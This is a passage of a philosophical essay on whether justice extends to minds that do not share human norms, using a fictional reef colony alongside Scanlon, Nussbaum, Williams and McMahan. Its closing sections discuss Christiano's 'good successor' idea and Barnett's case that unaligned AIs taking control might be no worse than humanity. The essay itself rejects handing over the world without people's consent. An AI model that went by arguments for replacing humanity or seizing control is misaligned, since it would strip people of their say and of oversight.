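In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes a test that does not use a veil of ignorance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introductory formulation, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply the test, we compare the objections individuals could make. If boats may use the channel whenever they like, the colony loses branches and feeding time. If boats must keep to high tide, the captain loses an hour. Her objection is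 weaker, so she cannot reasonably reject the high-tide rule.

Scanlon compares objections one at a time and does not add them up. He imagines a technician trapped under fallen equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as his. By the same reasoning, the captain's employer could not outweigh the colony's objection by pointing to thousands of shareholders who would each gain a penny.

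This does involve a shared norm. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes Scanlon's description of the aim as finding principles that others could not reasonably reject "insofar as they too have this aim". But a burglar who cares nothing for such principles still has some claims, because we can ask what he could reasonably reject if he did have the aim. He must be able to reason about principles, but he need not already be motivated by them.

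The colony may be unable to reason in this way. Scanlon leaves room for *trustees*, who would reject principles on behalf of beings that can fare well or badly but cannot argue. A trustee for an otter could reject a principle that allows people to trap otters for fun. But he doesn't think we have to use trustees. As Parfit quotes him, animals' pain gives us a reason to prevent and relieve it, and "failing to respond to this reason is a moral fault". Without trustees, trapping an otter for fun is still wrong in a broad sense, but the trapper does not violate a duty he owes to the otter.

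The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to giving animals trustees. In the lecture notes *Contractualism on animals*, he argues that people who had to agree on rules without relying on prior beliefs about animals' standing would not give animals basic rights. Elsewhere he asks why trees, stones and viruses may not have representatives if animals may. Humphreys suggests answering that only living things have interests to represent. This answer excludes stones, but it includes viruses if they count as alive, and it would exclude an artificial mind that could suffer.

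A better reply is that a trustee needs something to protect. If nothing could be good or bad for a stone, its trustee would have no objections to make. But then we must already know whether anything can be good or bad for an entity before we appoint its trustee. Appointing one therefore cannot tell the crew whether the colony qualifies, and can only help them work out what they owe the colony if it does.

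*A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (2021) proposes doing without trustees. It argues that we have duties to our dogs because of our relationships with them, and general duties to animals because they are the kind of being with which we *can* have relationships. This fits the channel rather well, since the crew and the colony have built up a sort of relationship there, but it fits solitary creatures less well. A mind that could feel pain but could never have a relationship with us seems to fall outside the account, and it is hard to see why its pain should count for less.

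### Weighing strange reasons

Even a colony that could reason might have values so strange that the crew could not tell which of its objections were reasonable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar likewise worry that we know so little about what might be good for artificial persons that we would have very little idea what they could reasonably reject.

Suppose the colony wants a rock kept dark at dusk, and pulls its glowing branches back from good feeding sites nearby to keep it that way. The crew see no point in this, but like Carlsmith's nice agent, they can still give the colony's wish some weight. They know what it is like to have a project that someone else might ruin. They can also see that steering their lamps away from the rock would take little effort, and that lighting it would defeat a purpose for which the colony gives up food.

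In an earlier article, Scanlon described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than food, but this doesn't give him as strong a claim to our help in building it as he would have to our help in getting enough to eat. Similarly, the colony's devotion to the rock would not oblige the crew to spend a month building a shade over it, though they might owe the colony a month's help if it were starving. Leaving the rock dark is a more modest demand, because the crew would only have to refrain from interfering.

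The crew can allow for some differences by choosing their principles carefully. Chappell's imaginary aliens think that suffering is good in itself, so a rule against hurting others would make little sense to them. A rule against doing things to someone's body over their objection would let the aliens hurt each other by agreement and still protect the crew. But no rule can satisfy a mind that mainly wants others to suffer against their will. The crew could understand such a mind's reasons, but it could not expect its victims to accept a principle that served those reasons, though it could still object to being hurt itself.

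So we can weigh a mind's reasons even when its values are strange to us. Not knowing what is at stake for it is a greater obstacle. If the crew cannot tell whether light on the rock would slightly annoy the colony or ruin its life's work, they cannot weigh its objection against their own reasons.

### Who makes the rules and whom they protect

Martha Nussbaum starts her objection to tying justice to reciprocity with people such as Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. When Nussbaum described her, Sesha was in her late twenties. She loved music and pretty dresses and hugged her parents, but because of cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability she would never walk, talk or read. She couldn't bargain, and she would always need more care than she could give in return. Yet most of us think a society that left her in a bare institution would be treating her unjustly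 as well as unkindly.

Nussbaum thinks contract theories mistakenly treat two questions as one: who chooses the principles of justice, and whom the principles are for. If people choose principles only for themselves, those who cannot take part in choosing get no direct protection. Rawls left severe disabilities for legislators to deal with once the basic principles were in place. Nussbaum replies that dependence is not a special case to add later, because we all begin life dependent on others and many of us end it that way.

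Nussbaum extends the argument to animals. In 55 BC the Roman leader Pompey staged a fight between humans and elephants. The trapped elephants seemed to plead with the crowd, which rose and cursed Pompey. Cicero wrote that people felt the elephants had a kind of fellowship with the human race. Nobody could have made a contract with the elephants, but Nussbaum thinks they suffered an injustice. She thinks compassion is too weak a word for what we owe them, since you can also feel compassion for someone dying of a disease that is nobody's fault. Calling cruelty to an animal unjust means saying that the animal has a right not to be treated that way.

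Her own theory, which she developed further in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), starts from *capabilities*, a creature's real opportunities to live and act in ways that matter for its kind. She argues that humans should have the chance to be healthy, form attachments, think, play and take part in politics, among other things, and that every animal should have the chance to flourish in its own way.

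Rawls could answer that not every serious duty is a duty of justice, and that duties of compassion may forbid just as much cruelty as duties of justice would. Duties of compassion might protect the elephants, but they wouldn't explain what Nussbaum thinks the crowd saw, which is that Pompey had wronged the elephants. Her reply is persuasive for any creature that plainly has a good of its own.

The colony is harder for Nussbaum. She thinks we have to judge which of a creature's powers are valuable, not assume that whatever it naturally does is good for it, and she suspects that some animals' pleasure in harming others is bad. If the crew apply this to the colony, they will have to decide whether dissolving the buds is part of its flourishing. They can only judge this by their own values, so her approach could bring back a kind of values test. She can limit this problem by using the judgement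 only to decide what to help a creature do. The colony could then have a claim to live and feed even if the crew refused to help it dissolve its buds.

She also thinks humans owe animals active protection partly because we already dominate their lives everywhere. If we had not, leaving them alone might have been the most respectful course. The crew have only just arrived, so they can still choose to do that.

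### What shared norms add

None of these philosophers makes justice depend on shared goals. They disagree about whether it depends on the ability to share norms, and about what we owe a being that lacks it:

| | What justice depends on | What we owe without it | What shared norms add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Enough power to make us feel the other's resentment | Gentle treatment | Settled property and promises, if power is roughly equal |
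| Gauthier | A gain for both sides from keeping a bargain | Nothing that self-interest can justify | Bargains that hold without a guard |
| Rawls | The two moral powers | Compassion and humanity | Equal citizenship and a fair share of what everyone produces |
| Scanlon | The ability to reason about principles, or perhaps a trustee | Attention to its pain | The ability to demand and accept a justification |
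| Nussbaum | Being an active creature with a good of its own | Nothing, if nothing can go well or badly for it | A part in framing the principles |

*Promises* are the clearest case. The captain can resolve to keep out at low tide, but a promise normally needs someone who understands it and can hold her to it. Some of the duty may still arise without a shared practice. Scanlon imagines two strangers from different peoples hunting on opposite banks of a river. A man's spear has landed on the woman's side, and her boomerang has landed on his. He gestures to make her expect that he will return her boomerang if she throws back his spear. She throws it back, and he walks off without returning the boomerang. Scanlon thinks he wrongs her because he deliberately led her to rely on him. Similarly, if the crew's routine has led the colony to grow young branches in the channel, the captain may owe the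 colony a warning before she changes the timetable, even if it does not understand promises.

*Blame* also requires an ability to recognise rules. If a branch of the colony blocks the channel at high tide, the crew may push it aside, but they can fairly resent the colony only if it could have recognised that it was breaking a rule. Otherwise they should respond as they would to driftwood or a straying child. A mind that recognises rules can apologise, make repairs and accept an apology from the crew.

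Shared norms also let two sides make joint rules for situations neither foresaw. The routine doesn't cover what to do when a storm shifts the sandbank and leaves the channel open for only an hour a day. Partners who both want fair terms could work out a new timetable. Without that shared aim, each side can only try something and see how the other reacts.

*Political standing*, a say in the rules for the whole bay, is the most demanding of these. On Rawls's view, a colony that understood fair terms should have such a say. A colony that did not understand them would need someone to speak for it, and the captain is a poor candidate because the captain wants the channel.

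Some duties lapse when the other side stops doing its part. If the colony understood the bargain and began to block the channel at high tide whenever it could get away with it, the bargain would no longer require the crew to stay out at low tide. The crew would still have to avoid breaking branches for no good reason, since that duty was never part of the bargain. If the colony blocked the channel because it was ill or confused, the crew should not treat it as a cheat.

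Suppose a diver is badly hurt at low tide and the captain has to get her out. If the colony shares the crew's norms, the captain can signal that it is an emergency and give up a high tide later to make up for it. If it doesn't, the captain should still go slowly and steer around what she can, but the colony may take the extra tide as an accident or a new rule.

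## Whether we may favour our own kind or those who share our values

A storm sweeps a diver and one of the colony's buds out of the bay. They drift apart, and the captain has time to reach only one. Suppose the crew have learned that each bud is a person. Most people would still expect the captain to go after the diver. She might explain that he is human, that he is one of her crew, or that he shares her values. If he were a stranger, or a brute who cut up buds for fun, not all of these reasons would favour saving him.

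### The human prejudice

Critics use the word *speciesism* for treating a being better just because it is human, and they compare it to racism and sexism. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) defended the practice in *The Human Prejudice*. He distinguishes the claim that human beings are simply more important than other creatures from the claim that they are more important *to us*. The first claim needs what he calls a cosmic point of view, from which God or the universe would rate its inhabitants. Williams thinks there is no such rating, though Renaissance writers who praised human dignity assumed that ours is high, and people who decide that we are insignificant because the galaxy is so large assume that it is very low.

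The second claim needs no such viewpoint, and his argument for relying on it goes roughly like this:

1. Human life can matter or fail to matter only from some point of view, and the universe doesn't have one.
2. From our own point of view, human beings matter in a special way. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.
3. Critics want a better reason, such as that people are rational and self-aware. But why should those traits count when being human does not? If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because it is simply better for the world to contain rational beings, the cosmic point of view has returned.
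4. So "she's a human being" can be a reason in its own right.

Williams also sees a difference between this reason and a racist's. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom stopped at "he's black", but went on to make false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" usually have no further claim to make. He admits that this doesn't prove them unprejudiced, since a prejudice might go so deep that nobody can explain it.

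The critics have a good answer to step 3. Teaching notes headed *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"* point out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. They can think that suffering is bad whoever suffers without appealing to any point of view beyond the human one. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but accepts something close to this. He does not object to someone who values sentience rather than humanity, as long as she admits her values have no firmer foundation than his.

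That makes the two positions equally strong, but a defender of the human prejudice needs his to be stronger. A racist's attachment to his race may also be basic to him, and the question in the notes about which group loyalties are acceptable is a reasonable one. Also, "he's one of us" persuades only members of the group, whereas any creature in pain could give "it hurts" as a reason if it could speak.

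The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon rather than carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species cannot be what we care about. Grau replies that the biologist's concept is not the relevant one. Like the philosopher Cora Diamond, he means the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and already contains moral attitudes. The silicon half of the population would still be human beings in that sense.

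This defends the concept against Savulescu's example, but it also makes the boundary less strict. If people made of silicon can be human beings because they live among us as we live, it is not obvious why a bud that grew up on the crew's ship could never become one of us.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends *moral individualism*, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on its group. He denies that belonging to our species or sharing in our way of life is enough to give a being a higher status than any animal. Diamond's best-known counterexample is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or sentience, yet we treat it differently from a dead pig because it was a human being. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, concedes that an individualist would have trouble justifying this custom, and asks whether we should doubt the theory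 or the custom. The custom shows that the idea of a human being matters to us, but people can honour their dead without treating any living creature worse, so the example gives little support for putting a bud second.

Williams also attacks the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Some utilitarians use this observer to correct our biases. Williams thinks that anyone who took in all the suffering on Earth, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that he had never proposed an observer who cared only about suffering, and that one who also took in everyone's happiness would not want to destroy the planet. Grau doubts that the happiness would do much to console someone in that much torment. He may be right about the torment, but an impartial judge does not have to feel everything she weighs. A hospital administrator ordering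 morphine can give every patient's pain equal weight without being in pain herself.

### Which side to take

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines aliens who want to destroy us. He thinks the ethical question there is easy, and we defend ourselves. His harder case is a gentler version of the Superhappies. These visitors are reasonable, kind and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that such societies cannot tolerate too much cultural independence, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

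Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against a larger one. He thinks they appeal to loyalty to their species, which we already rely on whenever we give a human being special consideration. We don't need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own. The collaborators appeal to principles they share with the aliens. Even if such principles exist, they may not explain how two very different species could live together, and it might be best for them to stay apart and promise not to attack each other.

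He then imagines a worse case, in which the aliens, still fair-minded and well informed, conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Those who regard loyalty to humanity as a prejudice might have to agree, and they would have to suspect that any reluctance they felt was self-serving. He writes that the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide that we had to be removed, but says that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give up their lives. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether anyone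 who rejects species loyalty can justify resistance *morally*.

People who reject the human prejudice can still justify resisting the aliens if they believe that persons of every species have rights. Warren's explorer may escape from the scientists who want to break him up into new people, and his being human needn't be part of the reason. Likewise, people have claims against aliens who would kill them for the benefit of others or alter their minds to improve them. A visiting Vulcan could resist for the same reasons. Singer can't easily appeal to such rights because he is a utilitarian, but someone can reject the human prejudice without being one.

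Williams's question is also useful when humans are the invaders. If the company sends a ship to dredge the reef for its quota, loyalty to humanity seems to favour the dredger. Las Casas faced a similar choice when he spoke against his own countrymen at Valladolid, and few people now think he was on the wrong side. Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and he thought critics of speciesism were often right about particular ways we treat animals. Species loyalty can still give the captain a reason to help a human, but it cannot determine who is in the right.

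### Favouring and harming

A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves a stranger's. McMahan points out that it would be absurd to infer that her reason not to *kill* the stranger's child is much weaker than her reason not to kill her own. He thinks the same is true of species. Even if we had stronger reasons to benefit or protect a human than a being of another species with similar capacities, our reasons not to torment or kill that being would be about as strong as our reasons not to do so to a human.

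Suppose the captain may give one of her crew as much weight as three strangers when she decides whom to rescue. She may then rescue the diver instead of two buds drifting the other way, but not instead of four. This weighting applies only to whom she helps, so she may not kill even one bud to save the diver. If the boat is full of buds she has already picked up, she may not throw one back to make room for him.

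The weight of three would probably come more from his being in her crew than from his being human. She and the divers have promised to look after each other, and they have shared meals and dangers for more than a year. McMahan allows that species membership alone might count for something, as the biological tie between parent and child perhaps does, but he expects it to count for very little. If the drifting man came from a ship the captain had never heard of, and the bud had followed her boat through the channel every morning since its release, it would no longer be obvious which of them she should fetch.

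She also may not play favourites where she has to be fair. She may give her own biscuits to whomever she likes, but the colony has a claim to the hours in the channel, so she has to divide them fairly. In the same way, a referee may not favour her daughter's team, however much she loves her daughter.

### Loyalty to values

Suppose the drifting diver is the one who cuts up buds for fun, and the bud once led a lost diver back to the boat. If the captain owes loyalty to her own species, she should favour the man. If she owes it to those who share her values, and she values kindness, she should favour the bud. On that second view, anyone who values kindness should favour a kind alien over a cruel human.

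This view is plausible about friendship and trust. The captain would be wise to choose the bud as her companion for a dangerous dive, and she has much better reasons to admire it. She should also take the buds' side while the man is cutting them up. But that has little to do with loyalty to anybody's values, since she should stop him even if the buds were spiteful and dull.

Lifeboat crews, however, do not ask drowning people about their character, and we would think less of them if they did. A cruel man still has a claim to life, at least while he is not attacking anybody. Bad values do not always end personal ties either. A mother may keep visiting a son imprisoned for murder out of loyalty to him rather than to his beliefs.

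Perhaps, too, the captain favours the bud because kindness is good, rather than because they *share* that value. A cruel sailor who meets a cruel alien shares a value with it, but that gives him no good reason to help it before anyone else. He has more reason to admire the kind bud, whose values he doesn't share. Sharing a value can matter more when the value is harmless, as when a stamp collector spends her Saturdays helping other collectors.

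This suggests how the crew may treat the two colonies, which are equal except that one looks after its young and the other sorts shells. If the crew have spare time and metal, they may help the first colony build a nursery, just as people may give to the charities they like best. But they may not dredge the second colony more readily, or break a promise to it, because they care less about sorting shells. If shared values could weaken the claims of outsiders, every religion could justify treating unbelievers worse, and frightened strangers would have a reason to pretend to agree.

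### Beings who are better than we are

A creature might have better values than any of us. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and his co-author Katić define a *post-person* as a being that can reason morally and always acts on its conclusions, whereas ordinary persons sometimes fail to. They argue that we should look for such beings in space:

1. It is admirable to seek moral education.
2. Morally superior beings could educate us if we could communicate with them.
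3. At least some of them, if they are possible at all, live on other planets.
4. Searching for extraterrestrial intelligence is the way to communicate with them.
5. So it is admirable to support the search.

They think any aliens we find will probably be post-persons. The typical Earth-like planet is about two billion years older than ours, so its inhabitants would have had longer to become wise, but also longer to destroy themselves. A civilisation that cannot control its aggression will eventually use its most dangerous weapons on itself, so the ones that survive are the better-behaved ones.

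But a civilisation could also survive because a tyrant crushed everyone who might have started a war, or because it attacked its neighbours before they could attack it. Survival shows only that a species has avoided destroying itself, and it may still treat others horribly. The second premise has a gap too, because Ćirković and Katić leave open whether post-persons would know more about morality than we do. A being that always does what it thinks right could teach us self-control, but if it had the conscience of Darwin's hive-bees, it would think it right to kill its brothers and would therefore do so.

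If the colony were better than the crew in both its beliefs and its conduct, the crew would have an excellent reason to listen to it, though not necessarily to obey it. Ćirković and Katić compare adopting an alien's values to a religious conversion, and insist that the change must be entirely free and sincere. A crew that adopted the colony's values out of fear would not have learned much from it.

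They also hold that moral superiority gives a being a higher moral *status*, which is harder to accept. Savulescu says something similar about intelligence, and admits that such a view gives cleverer people a greater right to live. Most of us don't think a saint has a stronger claim than her neighbour to the last seat in a lifeboat. If the diver and the bud have equal claims to life, the bud's better character doesn't change that.

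### Who should inherit the future

Ćirković and Katić also raise the possibility that others could realise everything we value, and do it better than we can. If so, perhaps we should be content to let them replace us. The most detailed discussion of this idea is about artificial minds. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when it would be good for an *unaligned* mind, one that isn't trying to do what we want, to take over from humanity. He called a mind a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

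Christiano warns against confusing whether a mind matters morally with whether it wants good things. People who imagine artificial minds as our children tend to assume they would fill the galaxy with strange new art. He thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling it with some descendant of the profit motive. Such a mind might be able to suffer, and we would then owe it decent treatment, but its ability to suffer would not be a reason to let it take over the galaxy.

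He nevertheless thinks that some unaligned minds would be good successors, partly because of an argument about reciprocity that he admits is strange. Suppose a civilisation is about to build a powerful AI and sees a 10 per cent risk of extinction. It could instead simulate evolution until another civilisation appeared, show the simulated people the outside world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get someone else's, and they would all avoid the risk.

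Selfish civilisations would spoil the scheme by accepting new worlds and never giving up their own. Christiano therefore proposes that each civilisation test the simulated people and hand over only to those who would do the same for others. The tests would have to be very accurate. Suppose that half of a hundred civilisations are generous and half are selfish, and that a world is worth nothing once a selfish civilisation controls it. If the fifty generous civilisations keep their worlds and accept the 10 per cent risk, about forty-five will survive. If they hand over at random, only about twenty-five of their worlds will go to generous successors. To do better than forty-five, they must choose a generous successor more than nine times out of ten.

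Christiano adds that we cannot be sure whether we are running the test or are the simulated people being tested. If we are simulated, our generosity might be what gets us out of the simulation.

One reader objected that we understand alien societies so poorly that predicting what they would do might be as hard as building an aligned AI. The simulated people might also guess that somebody was testing them and behave accordingly. The test also covers only one norm, so a civilisation could be scrupulous about passing on its world and still keep slaves. Christiano regards a good successor as a fallback and would much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time over the question. He guessed that good successors might recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by building an unaligned AI, but thought that further reflection could change the figure to nothing or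 to more than 90 per cent.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that someone who wants as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is, has no clear reason to prefer a human future over one shaped by unaligned AIs. He thinks even a mind that wanted only paperclips might enjoy getting them, as a person enjoys a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and in us, so he expects it to arise in most sophisticated minds. AIs that learn from human writing will probably also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Humans, meanwhile, spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, and the conscious creatures they create in the greatest numbers are the animals they eat.

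Barnett considers two other views that do favour humans. The first is that preserving the human species matters for its own sake. He rejects it as speciesist, and points out that it could justify letting billions of people die by delaying a cure for ageing for a century, if the delay made extinction one percentage point less likely. The second, which he finds compelling, is based on concern for the people who are alive now. These people have an obvious interest in AIs that share their preferences, including the preference not to die.

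Ryan, a reader of the post, objected that economic life would produce very little happiness as a by-product compared with what a mind could create on purpose. He concluded that we should ask who is more likely to try, and he expects thoughtful humans to come closer to his own values than AIs would. Barnett answered that a mind that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that creates happiness for others.

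Another reader, Rohin, offered a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including his. An aligned AI that weights all the human values equally would give his a thousandth of the weight, while an unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million would on average give his a millionth. Barnett replied that values are also drawn anew with each human generation, and Rohin answered that he shares far more background with future humans than with an AI.

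The model depends on the random draw, an assumption Barnett doubts because AIs learn from us. It also supports anyone who wants their own values to survive, whatever those values are. A slave owner in 1800 could have used the same calculation to argue against letting the next generation think for itself. So the model explains why we would favour successors who resemble us, but it doesn't show whether they would be better.

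### Approving of a successor and handing over the world

Even if Barnett is right that a future run by unaligned minds would be as good as ours or better, it would not follow that anybody may bring that future about. A man may be right that the family next door would take better care of his brother's house than his brother does, but he still can't give it to them.

Barnett argues that people alive today might gain by accepting a large risk. He cites the economist Chad Jones, who found that, on some assumptions, the wealth AI might bring would be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. On other assumptions, the acceptable risk is much lower, unless AI also greatly lengthens people's lives. Barnett compares this to driving, since most people accept a lifetime risk of more than 1 per cent of dying in a car. But a driver mostly decides for himself how much he drives, whereas a company that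 took a one-in-three risk of extinction would impose it on billions of people who had never agreed to it, many of whom would have refused. Those willing to take the risk can waive only their own claim not to be put in danger.

Successors could arrive without violating anybody's claims. If people freely chose to have fewer children until nobody was left, and other minds then settled the empty planet, the loss might be very sad, but nobody would have taken anything from anyone. The same goes for minds, such as the paperclip-lovers, that settle galaxies nobody owns. It would be different if the successors governed living people who had not accepted them, or if somebody made room for them by preventing those people from having children.

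This also bears on Barnett's disagreement with another reader, who argued that we should keep humans in control for now because we could still hand over control later if that turned out to be best. Barnett replied that this arbitrarily privileges human values. His objection would hold if the argument were that humans are the best judges of what the universe should contain. But people have a claim to a say in their own lives and their own world, whether or not they are wiser than whoever might replace them. The inhabitants of the reef have the same claim, even if the company thinks it could run the bay much better.

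Suppose the captain comes to believe that the colony is kinder and wiser than humanity, and it asks her to help it take over the Earth. She has no right to help it do that, because the Earth is not hers to give. She may still give the colony her lamp and her share of the scrap metal, and spend the rest of her life beside the bay.
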